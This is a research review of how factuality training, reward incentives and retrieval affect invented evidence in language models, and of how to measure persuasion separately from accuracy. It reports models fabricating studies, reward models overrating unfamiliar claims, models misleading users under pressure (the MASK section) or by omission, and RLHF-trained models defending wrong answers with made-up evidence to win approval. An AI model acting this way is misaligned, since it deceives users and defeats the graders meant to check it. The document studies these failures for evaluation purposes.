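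In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) extended the work to long answers. They split the training answers into single claims, asked the untrained Qwen3 4B model five questions about each claim, and sampled two replies per question. A claim counted as known if the replies to at least two questions supported it and the replies to no more than two contradicted it. They then trained three models on the same prompts, varying the share of known claims in the answers, and tested each model on 500 biographies and 500 mixed subjects.

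| Known share of factual claims in training | Claims per training answer | Biographies refused | Supported claims, biographies | Supported claims, mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

Reducing the share of known answers in the training set from all to half lowered scores on biographies by 12 points, and removing the other half lowered them very little further. The linear relationship from the short-answer experiment therefore doesn't seem to hold here. All three training sets contained 302 refusals, yet one model refused 214 biographies and another refused 4. The models apparently learned when to refuse from whether the other training answers matched what they knew.

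Refusals also account for some of the gain in accuracy. The percentages leave out refused biographies, and in a related comparison Becker and colleagues found that almost all refusals were on subjects about which an ordinarily trained model hallucinated. The scores also exclude claims that the checking model marks as "not known", so an invented study that the reference documents don't mention could go uncounted.

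### Why true evidence in training is not enough

A model can learn to invent evidence even if a developer allows only real studies in the chosen answers. A training pair about speed limits contains studies about speed limits. For a question about school uniforms, the pair has taught the model only that a good answer cites studies. Training may help the model recall relevant studies it has already learned, but if it has learned none, it can still follow the pattern by inventing them.

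*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared training models on true text, taken from Wikipedia, with training them on their own claims. It used three 7-billion-parameter models, matched the number of claims per example, and tested the models on new subjects. The share of correct claims in Mistral's biographies was 29.6% before this training, 54.9% after training on Wikipedia, and 69.5% after training on its own claims, checked against Wikipedia. The share was highest, at 76.6%, when a simple classifier used Mistral's internal activations to select which of its own claims were likely to be true, and the model was trained on those. Mistral's answers also shrank from 63 claims to about 10, so part of each improvement came from making fewer claims.

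Training on Wikipedia text made two of the three models worse on book and film plots than they were with no extra training. Llama 2 fell from 47.4% to 25.8% and Gemma from 28.7% to 21.4%, while Mistral rose from 13.6% to 34.4%.

Training a model on its own text doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because that text can contain errors. The version of FLAME that Becker and colleagues tested trains a model on its own answers without checking them. On mixed subjects, 73.0% of the resulting claims were supported, against 76.6% with ordinary fine-tuning.

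In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled several answers to each question from the model being trained, scored each answer by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported, and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as chosen. DPO on these pairs gave a 7-billion-parameter model a factual error rate 58% lower than that of Llama 2's chat version on biographies, and 40% lower on medical questions. The same training method can therefore reduce false claims when the more accurate answer is marked as chosen and neither answer contains much that the model doesn't already know.

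### Running out of reliable facts

The more persuasive models in AISI's trials made more checkable claims and were less accurate. AISI offers "one possible explanation", which is that as models add information, they eventually run out of facts they can state reliably and turn to weaker material. This is a hypothesis, since AISI describes the question as an aim of future research.

In a hypothetical example, a model makes 8 claims about speed limits with 95% accuracy, so 0.4 are false on average. Pressure for detail then leads it to add 17 claims with 60% accuracy, of which 6.8 are false on average. The answer now contains 7.2 false claims out of 25, and its accuracy is 71%. If accuracy had stayed at 95%, only 1.25 of the 25 claims would have been false, so most of the increase comes from the lower accuracy of the added claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer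 is true falls from 66% to about 1 in 9,000.

There are theoretical reasons to expect a limit of this kind. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider a pre-trained model as a sorter of valid statements from errors, and prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text and is normally small. Birthdays follow no pattern, and each person has 364 wrong ones. For a birthday the model never saw, sorting the right date from the wrong ones is no better than a coin toss, so the bound is close to 1. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Author names and percentages in little-cited studies resemble birthdays, since nobody can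 work them out from other facts.

There is less direct evidence. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* fixed the number of claims because answer length had affected accuracy in pilot runs. Becker and colleagues also tested OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. On mixed subjects, the DPO stage raised the number of supported claims from 6,939 to 7,566, but their share fell from 77.9% to 76.6%. Those figures imply about 970 additional claims, of which only about 65% were supported. Exhaustion would produce this pattern, although DPO may have changed the earlier claims as well. On biographies, the same stage raised refusals from 9 to 200 and the supported share from 30.7% to 45.7%, so preference training doesn't always make a model claim more than it knows.

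Longer answers can also be more accurate. In another method, Becker and colleagues had the untrained model draft answers, removed the unsupported claims, and trained on the rest. Having the model expand its drafts first raised the number of supported claims in the trained model's output from 6,344 to 7,842, and their share from 79.2% to 80.1%. In their experiment on known claims, the model trained only on known claims made about 16 checkable claims per answer on mixed subjects, while the one trained only on unknown claims made about 12. The model that made more claims was also more accurate, which exhaustion alone would not predict.

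A shortage of facts also doesn't explain why a model keeps writing, because it could stop after eight claims or write that it has no more.

### Rewards for guessing and for unchecked sources

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. They argue that most tests developers use to compare models are scored this way, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. In an example close to invented evidence, they asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

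Their account of scoring is an argument, not an experiment, but Kang and colleagues had already tested the incentive to guess. They trained a model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. On a question with four options, a random guess scores an average of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also scored −3, but it increasingly declined when doing so scored 0.

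These rewards came from a grader that had the correct answers. A grader who can't check a citation may give an invented study the full 2 points. If graders look up a share c of citations and catch every invented study they look up, an invented study earns 2(1 − c) − 3c = 2 − 5c points on average. Inventing a study therefore earns more than declining if graders check fewer than 40% of citations. Checking that many is expensive. Tian and colleagues cite an estimate that a professional needs about nine minutes to check one short biography, and that checking 505 cost about $2,000.

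Automated graders have a related weakness. Kang and colleagues trained a reward model, built on Llama 2, on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that a fact-checking program had scored. Some of the correct claims were ones the reward model could not verify, so it learned to score unfamiliar claims too highly. A second reward model, trained on Llama 2's own answers, did not, because unfamiliar claims in those answers were mostly wrong. After reinforcement learning with the first reward model, 53% of the facts in generated biographies were true, compared with 64% with the second. For plots, the figures were 54% and 80%.

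There is therefore good evidence that models have an incentive to guess when the grader can tell right from wrong, and that some reward models overrate unfamiliar claims. This work does not establish whether human graders reward an answer merely for citing a source, because Kang and colleagues used no human graders and Kalai and colleagues wrote about benchmarks.

### What retrieval changes

Many systems search for documents and put them in the prompt before the model answers. This process, called retrieval, gives the model more facts to use and makes checking easier, because a grader can compare the answer with the documents. But a model that has learned to add impressive details may still add them.

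*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen et al., 2025) tested whether models could write answers using only the claims they were given. In two tasks, summarising news and answering from long documents, the models were allowed to leave claims out. Every model still made unsupported claims in at least 30% of its outputs. The paper's headline figure, failure in over 70% of outputs, comes from six other tasks and also counts omitted claims as failures. The strongest models tested were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

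He et al. reduced the problem by training on preference pairs. They took a full answer and its list of claims, deleted some claims from the list, and had a model write a new answer from the rest. The original answer is preferred when the prompt contains the full list, but the new answer is preferred when the prompt contains the shortened list, because the original then includes unsupported claims. After training on these pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average share of supported claims in the two tasks rose from 73.6% to 93.3%.

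A claim can be supported by the prompt and still be false. One of the tests gives the model claims that Oscar Wilde discovered quantum mechanics, and the model passes by repeating them. Similarly, a system that retrieves a web page about Dr Marsh's study could cite the page accurately and still mislead the reader.

Retrieval can even do harm if the developer uses it only to write training answers. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a model trained on answers written with retrieved documents became less factual than one trained on answers written without them. The documents probably added facts the model didn't know, and the model no longer had the documents when it answered new questions.

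### Telling the explanations apart

Kaplan and colleagues distinguished between rival explanations of forgetting by changing the names of made-up places, a change for which the explanations predicted different results. A similar approach would work for invented evidence.

| Explanation | What to vary | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Learned form | Whether the model already knew the real studies in its training answers | More invented studies after training on unfamiliar ones, even in short answers |
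| Exhaustion | How many studies the user requests from the same model | Real studies first and invented ones later, with a later switch on well-documented subjects |
| Unchecked reward | Whether graders look up sources, and whether "I know of no study" can win | Fewer invented studies when graders check or when admitting ignorance pays |

Each test would have to hold the other two factors constant. Becker and colleagues came close for learned form but did not fix the number of claims per answer. Early errors in a long answer also complicate the test for exhaustion, because they can lead to more errors later. Asking for each additional study in a fresh conversation, with a list of the real ones already cited, would remove that effect.

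The untrained model serves as a control. If it invents as many studies as the trained model when a user asks each for 25, then training increased fabrication by making answers longer. If the trained model invents more at the same length, running out of real studies can't be the whole explanation, and the developer has to examine what the training answers contained and how the graders judged them.

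## Measuring persuasiveness and factual accuracy separately

To find out whether training has made a model both more convincing and less truthful, a researcher needs to measure how far its answers change people's opinions and how many of the claims in those answers are true. If a reader changes her mind about speed limits after reading about Dr Marsh's study, that is evidence that the answer is persuasive, but the study may still not exist. Checking the claims doesn't show whether the answer would change anyone's mind, even if they are all correct.

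### Five measures of persuasion

Researchers have measured persuasion in several ways, and the results don't mean the same thing.

| Measure | How it would work for the speed-limit answer | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Belief change against a control group | Chance decides who reads the answer, and everyone then states an opinion on the lower limit | How far the answer changed average opinion |
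| Before-and-after change | The same readers state their opinion twice | That opinion moved, but not why |
| Rating | Readers score how convincing the answer is | How convincing it seems |
| Pairwise win | Readers pick the more persuasive of two answers | Which one seems more persuasive |
| Simulated receiver | A language model reports its belief before and after reading | How the answer affects that model |

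In a randomised trial, the persuasive effect is

E = Ȳ_T − Ȳ_C,

where Ȳ_T is the average final opinion in the treatment group, which met the persuasive message, and Ȳ_C is the average in the control group, which did not. If support for the lower limit ends at 58 out of 100 in the treatment group and 52 in the control group, the effect is 6 points. A news report about a road accident during the trial would reach both groups, so the subtraction removes its influence.

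The choice of control group matters. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), a persuasion study with 7,996 readers, gave everyone five paragraphs, one of them about an unrelated subject, and used the change in opinion after that paragraph as the baseline for the others. Jones and Bergen describe a less clear case from the 2024 American election. People who discussed the candidates' policies with a language model moved towards Joe Biden, from 50.8% to 52.4% on average, while a control group that only wrote down their thoughts on political questions showed no similar change. This comparison can't show whether the shift came from a slant in the models' answers or just from reading about policies.

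### Regression to the mean

Without a control group, opinion can appear to move when nobody has been persuading anyone. People don't answer an opinion question in exactly the same way twice, and those who gave an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time. If the two sets of answers have the same average m and the same spread, and correlate at ρ, the expected second answer is

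m + ρ(first answer − m).

Suppose that m is 50 and ρ is 0.8. A researcher who recruits only strong opponents of the lower limit, with a score of 10, can expect them to average 50 + 0.8 × (10 − 50) = 18 the next time, a rise of 8 points even if they read nothing. A control group of equally strong opponents would also rise by 8 points, so subtracting the control group's change would remove this effect.

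The same problem affects the choice of the best model or conversation. A conversation may show the largest change in opinion because the model argued well or because the participant moved the slider carelessly, so a developer who picks the top conversations as training examples will include some that ranked high by luck. Hackenburg and colleagues guarded against this when they estimated how persuasive their best combination of methods could be. They fitted a statistical model to other conversations, used it to predict which 500 conversations would persuade most, and only then looked at the effect of those 500.

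### Sample size, dropouts and follow-up

Researchers can ask participants for their opinions beforehand and also include a control group. The initial answers then explain much of the variation between people, which makes the effect easier to detect. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared asking only afterwards with asking both before and after in six experiments, and found no significant difference in the estimated effects. Researchers used to worry that asking twice would distort the result, because participants might try to appear consistent or guess what the experimenter wanted.

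In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) tested the same question on 13,163 Americans and did find a small, consistent reduction in measured effects when people answered twice. They still recommend the design for most purposes, even in very short surveys, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. Their experiments used short pieces of information and changes of wording, so the reduction may differ after a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot.

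Jordan and colleagues report that detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations with 80% probability takes around 1,000 people if they give their opinions only after the persuasion attempt, and about 200 to 600 if they also give them beforehand. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 1-point difference is 0.04 standard deviations, a fifth as large, so detecting it takes 25 times as many people, or 5,000 to 15,000 with both questions. Many persuasion experiments are too small to detect a 1-point difference between two models.

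People who leave early can also bias a trial. If a model's pushy messages drive away participants who disagree with them, those who remain will look easier to persuade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after random assignment, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. The researchers repeated the analysis assuming that those who left had not changed their minds, and the main results held.

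Most trials measure the final opinion within minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed some participants after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. At that rate, a 9-point effect would shrink to between 3 and 4 points. Jones and Bergen describe a study of conspiracy beliefs in which a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo lowered belief by about 16.5 points compared with an unrelated conversation, and the effect persisted at follow-ups after ten days and two months. For fabricated evidence, a follow-up should also measure belief in particular claims, because a reader's support for the lower limit may fade while she still believes the 43% figure.

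A change in stated opinion also may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and on behaviour. In one of its studies, the amount participants said they had learned correlated with the change in their attitudes (0.85) but not with the change in their behaviour (−0.16). Instructing the model to argue with information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour, such as signing a petition. An opinion scale may therefore overstate how well an answer full of evidence, real or invented, would work in a campaign that needs people to act.

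### Ratings and pairwise choices

Persuasiveness ratings are easy to collect because researchers don't need a control group or a measure of participants' initial opinions. But people may rate an answer highly because they already agree with it. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), supporters of a position found a model that argued for it more persuasive, while critics preferred the model that argued against it. The changes in participants' opinions differed substantially from these ratings.

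*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, reports a correlation of 0.41, corrected for noisy measurement, between people's ratings of messages and their attitudes. It concludes that ratings are useful for testing messages before a campaign. Jones and Bergen cite the same work as evidence that the relationship is relatively weak.

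Even a strong correlation of this kind would not show that the higher-rated message is the better one. In the invented example below, three people read message A and three others read message B.

| | Ratings out of 10 | Average rating | Change in opinion | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 2, 6, 10 | 6 |
| Message B | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 4, 8, 12 | 8 |

Among the six readers, those who rated their message higher also changed their opinions more (a correlation of 0.83). Yet message A has the higher average rating and message B has the larger average effect, so a developer who chose by rating would choose the less effective one. The relevant correlation is between average rating and average effect across many messages. In published comparisons, the higher-rated message was the more effective one only slightly more than half the time.

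Two readers who find a text equally persuasive may still give it different scores, and pairwise choices avoid this problem. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) collected 2,697 pairs, each containing a short text and a model's rewrite of it. Three people judged each pair, choosing the text with more persuasive language and marking the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. The researchers converted these judgements to a scale from −3 to 3 and averaged them. An average near zero can mean that the texts were equally persuasive or that the judges disagreed.

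The judges agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Pauli and colleagues say they measured a style of writing, not whether it persuaded anyone. They also asked the models to keep each rewrite close to the original in length, because length might be a superficial sign of persuasion. The models still tended to write a little more when told to be more persuasive.

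The results were weakest on texts that resembled real arguments. These were excerpts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When a model had tried to make an excerpt more persuasive, the judges' choices did not match the instructions it was given. Pauli and colleagues suspect that jargon made these texts difficult for both models and judges. A win rate calculated from this dataset, or from the preference pairs in DPO, can't show whether either text would move opinion by 1 point or by 10.

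### Simulated receivers

Developers like to train against a language model because they can collect its belief reports thousands of times a day at little cost, but its answers may not represent people's well. Jones and Bergen cite 2024 work in which models' judgements of persuasiveness correlated fairly well with human ones. More recent comparisons with individual people are less encouraging.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used ChangeMyView because the person who starts a discussion there publicly marks replies that changed their view. They took 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair from the same discussion, in which one reply had changed the poster's view and the other hadn't. They asked eight models to play the original poster and judge each reply separately. The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, while random guessing would be wrong in 50%.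 Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, with GPT-5.5 doing best.

The models made different kinds of mistakes. GLM-4.7 mostly rejected arguments that had worked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly accepted arguments that had failed. But the models agreed with one another much more than with people, so averaging several models' answers would not remove their shared error.

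Some of these errors concern evidence. Longer replies and replies with links were more successful with both people and models. But the models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, such as expertise and authoritative sources, and less to emotional appeals. Replies that introduced new material did better with people, while replies that stayed close to the original post did better with the models. A persuader trained against such a receiver might learn to cite more authorities than a human audience would reward. Because the analysis uses existing replies, it can't show that the links themselves changed anyone's mind. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the linked evidence was sound.

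In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) matched each simulated person to a real one. They asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on three subjects, including universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six models then predicted each person's final opinion from the same comments, the person's initial opinion, and a description of their personality and background. Five models showed no significant bias on average, but their predictions for individuals were off by 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, was off by 0.90.

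An unbiased average can hide large errors that cancel out. In all six models, simulated opinions changed more often than people's opinions did, but by smaller amounts, and the models failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Without people's real initial opinions, the predictions failed altogether, and personal descriptions didn't make up for the missing opinions. This is a particular problem for multi-turn simulations, where each new belief depends on the last one.

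*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated receiver that records its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a structure of linked probabilities, and updates them after each message. It scored 81 for human-likeness, against 64 for ordinary prompted models and 80 for a human reference. This makes it a better tool for choosing which answers to test, but it may still respond to invented evidence differently from a person, and only a trial with people can establish whether it does.

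### From an answer to a list of claims

To measure accuracy, a checker first splits an answer into claims. These can be whole sentences or the smallest possible facts, but He and colleagues explain that a sentence may mix true and false information, while a tiny fact may lose context that the checker needs. In the answer about speed limits, "child casualties fell by 43%" is too small because it leaves out the place and time. He and colleagues use claims between these extremes, such as "child casualties fell by 43% within two years in towns that cut the limit to 20 miles an hour".

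An answer's accuracy score depends on how finely the checker divides it into claims. If an answer has one true sentence and one false one, its accuracy is 50% by sentence, but 20% if the checker splits the false sentence into four false claims. A model can also raise its score with padding. An answer with 7 true claims out of 8 is 87.5% accurate, and adding 12 trivial truths, such as "children often walk to school", raises it to 95% without removing the false claim. Evaluators should therefore report the number of false claims along with the percentage.

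The checker then removes statements that evidence can't confirm or refute, such as opinions, advice and metaphors. For example, the checker would remove "councils should act now" but keep "most councils have acted". Vague claims like "experts agree" are harder to classify, so two checkers may get different counts if one keeps them and the other doesn't.

For each remaining claim, the checker looks for evidence in a closed record like that of an Old Bailey trial, in a reference work or on the open web. On the web, a search may find only pages that repeat the false claim, or may find nothing. The checker then labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not found, or gives it a score. With the simplest labels, accuracy is

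(number of supported claims) / (number of checkable claims).

This figure also depends on how researchers average it over many conversations. Suppose one conversation has 2 claims, both true, and another has 20 claims, 12 of them true. The average of the two percentages is 80%, but only 14 of the 22 claims, or 64%, are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used the average of percentages when they compared individual models, and left out conversations with no checkable claims. That method describes a typical conversation, while pooling the claims from all conversations describes a typical claim. Pooling gives more weight to conversations with many claims, where persuasion training is most likely to reduce accuracy.

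### How accurate the checkers are

Automatic claim-checking developed quickly from 2023. FActScore, by Min and colleagues (2023), split biographies into small facts and checked them against Wikipedia. Its automatic version produced scores within 2 percentage points of those from human checkers, but it required each subject to have a Wikipedia page. SAFE, built by researchers at Google DeepMind in 2024, used Google searches instead. It agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged SAFE to be right in 76, which shows that human labels also contain many errors. VeriScore, by Song and colleagues (2024), extracted only verifiable claims. The study by He and colleagues used its extractor.

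Newer systems are faster, but they may score well only because they agree with an older program. VeriFastScore (2025) trains a single model to extract and check all the claims in an answer together. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for whole models, so it is better suited to ranking models than to judging one answer. Any mistakes it learned from VeriScore count as agreement in these correlations.

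Hackenburg and colleagues compared their automated fact-checker with human fact-checkers on persuasive text. In their audit of 466,769 claims, GPT-4o extracted the claims, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored each one from 0 to 100, with a short reason and links to its sources. Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers then examined 198 messages. Their counts of checkable claims correlated with the program's at 0.87, and their accuracy scores correlated with the program's at 0.84.

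These are good results, but a correlation doesn't show whether the program is too lenient. If it gave every message 10 points more than the professionals did, the correlation would stay the same and more claims would pass the threshold of 50. Hackenburg and colleagues also chose the messages to cover the whole range of accuracy evenly. That tests the program on inaccurate messages as well as accurate ones, but it tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would, because most ordinary messages are fairly accurate and so hard to rank. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o. A model trained to persuade may make different errors, and a program that catches an outdated figure may still miss a convincing fabricated study.

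A better validation for this purpose would report, for each model, the share of true claims that the checker accepts and the share of false claims that it catches. It would also include a separate set of invented studies.

### Checking whether a source exists and supports the claim

General accuracy scores can miss fabrication. Suppose child casualties really did fall by about 43% in some group of towns, and a different institute reported it. A checker who searches for the figure will find that report and mark the claim accurate, even though Dr Marsh and her study are invented. To catch this, the checker has to verify the source as a separate claim.

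She first looks for the source in library catalogues, publishers' records and the institute's own publications, and compares the title, authors and year. A working link is not enough, because it may lead to a different paper. If she finds nothing, she should label the source "not found", and a closer search should follow before anyone calls it fabricated.

If the source exists, she reads the relevant passage and checks the figure, the population and the conclusion. A real study of 30-mile-an-hour roads doesn't support a claim about 20-mile-an-hour roads.

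| Source | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exists and supports the claim | True | Sound evidence |
| Exists but does not support the claim | True or false | Misrepresented evidence |
| Does not exist | True | Fabricated evidence that an accuracy score can miss |
| Does not exist | False | Fabricated evidence and a false claim |

Early systems often cited sources that did not exist or did not support the claim. Walters and Wilder (2023) looked up the references in short papers written by ChatGPT and found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 did not exist. Many of the real references contained substantive errors. Liu and colleagues (2023) examined search engines that write answers with citations. About a quarter of the citations did not fully support the sentence they accompanied, even though these systems had real pages to cite. These figures are too old to describe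 current models, but they show why a checker needs to test for both problems.

### Accuracy and honesty

A false claim doesn't show whether the model had better information. The MASK benchmark, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests this by asking a model each question in two settings. In one, the prompt gives the model a reason to mislead, for example by making it the spokesperson for a company with something to hide. In the other, a neutral prompt asks for the facts more than once to check whether the model's answer is stable. MASK treats the neutral answer as the model's belief. It counts a model as honest if its answer under pressure agrees with that belief, and as accurate if the belief is true.

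Applied to a cited study, the comparison gives four cases.

| The study | Neutral answer | What the model tells the user | Fact-checker's verdict | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | It does not exist | It exists | False | No |
| Invented | It exists | It exists | False | Yes |
| Real | It does not exist | It exists | True | No |
| Real | It exists | It exists | True | Yes |

The model in the top row answers correctly when asked neutrally, so MASK would count it as accurate, even though it tells the user something false. A fact-checker sees only the statement to the user and can't distinguish this model from the one in the row below. Ren and colleagues found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Giving a model more knowledge may therefore reduce its mistakes without changing its tendency to mislead.

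MASK, like the test Wei and colleagues used on their prosecutor model, depends on whether a neutral question reveals what the model would otherwise treat as true.

Jones and Bergen argue that hallucinations are probably not the main risk of AI deception, because they occur at random and so are less likely to mislead society in a consistent direction. They note that professional fact-checkers checked a sample of 128 claims from the conversations about conspiracy theories and found 99.2% true and none false. The argument is weaker for a model that has to defend a position. Whether or not such a model can identify Dr Marsh's study as invented, it cites the study to support that position, so its errors all mislead the reader in the same direction.

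A model can also mislead without making any false claim. Jones and Bergen describe an experiment in which six models had a goal, such as increasing vaccination, that conflicted with telling the user everything. All six were truthful less than half the time, in part because they left out information such as side effects. Checking a model's claims can't detect this, because an omitted side effect isn't among the claims. Measuring omissions requires a list of what an honest answer should have included.

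### A worked example

Suppose researchers compare model A with model B, which has had persuasion training. Each model writes one answer about speed limits, and a randomised trial measures each answer's effect against the same control group. The researchers then delete the false claims from B's answer and test the edited version on new participants.

| | Model A | Model B | B without its false claims |
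|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 6 points | 9 points | 8 points |
| Checkable claims | 8 | 20 | 15 |
| True claims | 7 | 15 | 15 |
| False claims | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 75% | 100% |

From A to B, accuracy falls by 12.5 percentage points, and a reader sees five false claims instead of one. The percentage makes this change look smaller than it is for the reader. The reader also sees more than twice as many true claims.

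B's effect falls from 9 points to 8 without the false claims, so about 1 point depended on them. This holds only if the checker found all the false claims and deleted no true ones, and if the deletions did not damage the rest of the answer, for example by leaving an argument without its conclusion. The difference must also be real, and a trial would need thousands of people to distinguish 1 point from chance. The method works only for a fixed text. In a conversation, the user would have replied differently to the edited messages, and the model would then have written something else.

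Even if all of this holds, the lost point doesn't show that falsehood persuades, because the edited answer is also shorter and has five fewer claims. In the trials of Hackenburg and colleagues, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so removing any five claims might reduce the effect by about 1.5 points. That figure comes from comparing different prompts and may not apply to a single edited answer, but the number of claims alone could explain the loss. To test falsehood itself, the researchers would have to replace the five false claims with five true ones of similar length and strength. If the effect returned to 9 points, B would have been just as persuasive with real evidence.

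The accuracy figures also assume a perfect checker. If the checker accepts a share s of true claims and catches a share t of false ones, an answer with true accuracy a receives a measured accuracy of

a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − t).

With s at 95% and t at 80%, A scores 85.6% and B scores 76.3%, so the gap shrinks but B is still clearly worse. If persuasion training has made B's inventions more plausible, and the checker catches only 40% of them, B scores 86.3% and appears slightly more accurate than A.

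How the checker treats missing sources can also reverse the order. If three of B's five false claims cite studies that nobody can find, and the checker drops those claims as unverifiable, B's accuracy becomes 15 out of 17, or 88.2%. Excluding the claims with fabricated sources would lead the researchers to conclude that persuasion training had made the model more truthful.

### Separating length, evidence and truth

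B's answer differs from A's in length, number of claims and truth, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered. A factorial experiment varies each feature independently. Researchers write answers of 150 or 300 words, with two or eight pieces of evidence that are either all real or all invented. They then randomly assign each participant to one of the eight resulting versions or to a control group. The following invented results show persuasive effects in points.

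| | 2 real | 2 invented | 8 real | 8 invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 300 words | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

To find the effect of one feature, the researchers average over the others. The versions with eight pieces of evidence average 7.75 points and those with two average 4.5, so more evidence adds 3.25 points. Greater length adds 1.25. Invented evidence averages 6.25 points and real evidence 6, a difference of only 0.25. In this example, training a model on readers' opinions would teach it to add evidence, but would give it almost no incentive to use real evidence instead of invented evidence.

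The design uses participants efficiently because everyone who reads an answer helps to measure all three effects. With 1,000 people per version, each comparison is between two groups of 4,000. The table also shows whether the effect of one feature depends on the others. Inventing the evidence makes a difference only in the long answers with eight pieces of evidence, but a single 1-point difference between groups of 1,000 could easily be due to chance.

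The versions need to match in more than word count. Invented studies often report more impressive results than real ones, so an experiment that compares an invented fall of 43% with a real fall of 12% tests the size of the number as well as its truth. The researchers can keep the figure the same and change only whether the source exists, which isolates the effect of fabricated sources, or keep the source and change the figure, which isolates the effect of false findings. The extra words in the long versions should add explanation without adding checkable claims. Because some participants will read invented studies about a real policy, the researchers have to tell them afterwards exactly what was false.

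Researchers can adapt the same design to trained models by using instructions that set the length and the number of claims. A persuader limited to true statements would provide the real-evidence condition. Models don't follow such instructions perfectly, so the researchers should count the words and claims in each model's output.

Fact-checkers, whether people or programs, should not know which model or condition a claim came from, or how persuasive the answer was. Someone who knows that an answer moved opinion by 9 points may look harder for tricks in it. The researchers can mix the claims from all versions and remove the labels. They should also decide in advance what counts as checkable and how to treat sources that nobody finds, because those decisions can change which model looks more accurate.

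Evaluators should plot persuasive effect against accuracy, with an uncertainty range for each point, and plot the number of false claims separately. The first plot would show model A as less persuasive but more accurate than model B. Multiplying effect by accuracy would give A a score of 5.25 and B a score of 6.75, so a developer who looked only at this score would choose B, despite its five false claims.

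## Trials in which trained models persuade people

Training on human approval can make a model's answers more convincing without making them more correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results under a time limit. People approved more of the models' answers after training than before, although no more of them were correct. On the reading questions, the trained model sometimes defended wrong answers with made-up evidence.

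The people in that experiment marked answers, and nobody measured whether their opinions changed. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and checked the models' claims in the same conversations, so their trials can show whether a method that makes a model more persuasive also makes it less accurate.

### Three experiments in Britain

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, released the results in July 2025 and published them in *Science* that December. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. All were UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample was not representative, but weighting the key results to match the census by age, sex and education made little difference.

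Participants each received one of 707 political positions, on subjects such as housing, tax and immigration. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 on three items, explained their view in writing, had a text conversation with a model, and then rated the same items again. In the treatment group, the model was instructed to persuade them using a strategy picked at random from a set of eight. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

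In the first two experiments, most of the control group chatted with a model about something non-political, and a few read a non-political text. To test a trained model against an untrained one, the researchers compared the final opinions of people who had talked to each, without using the control group.

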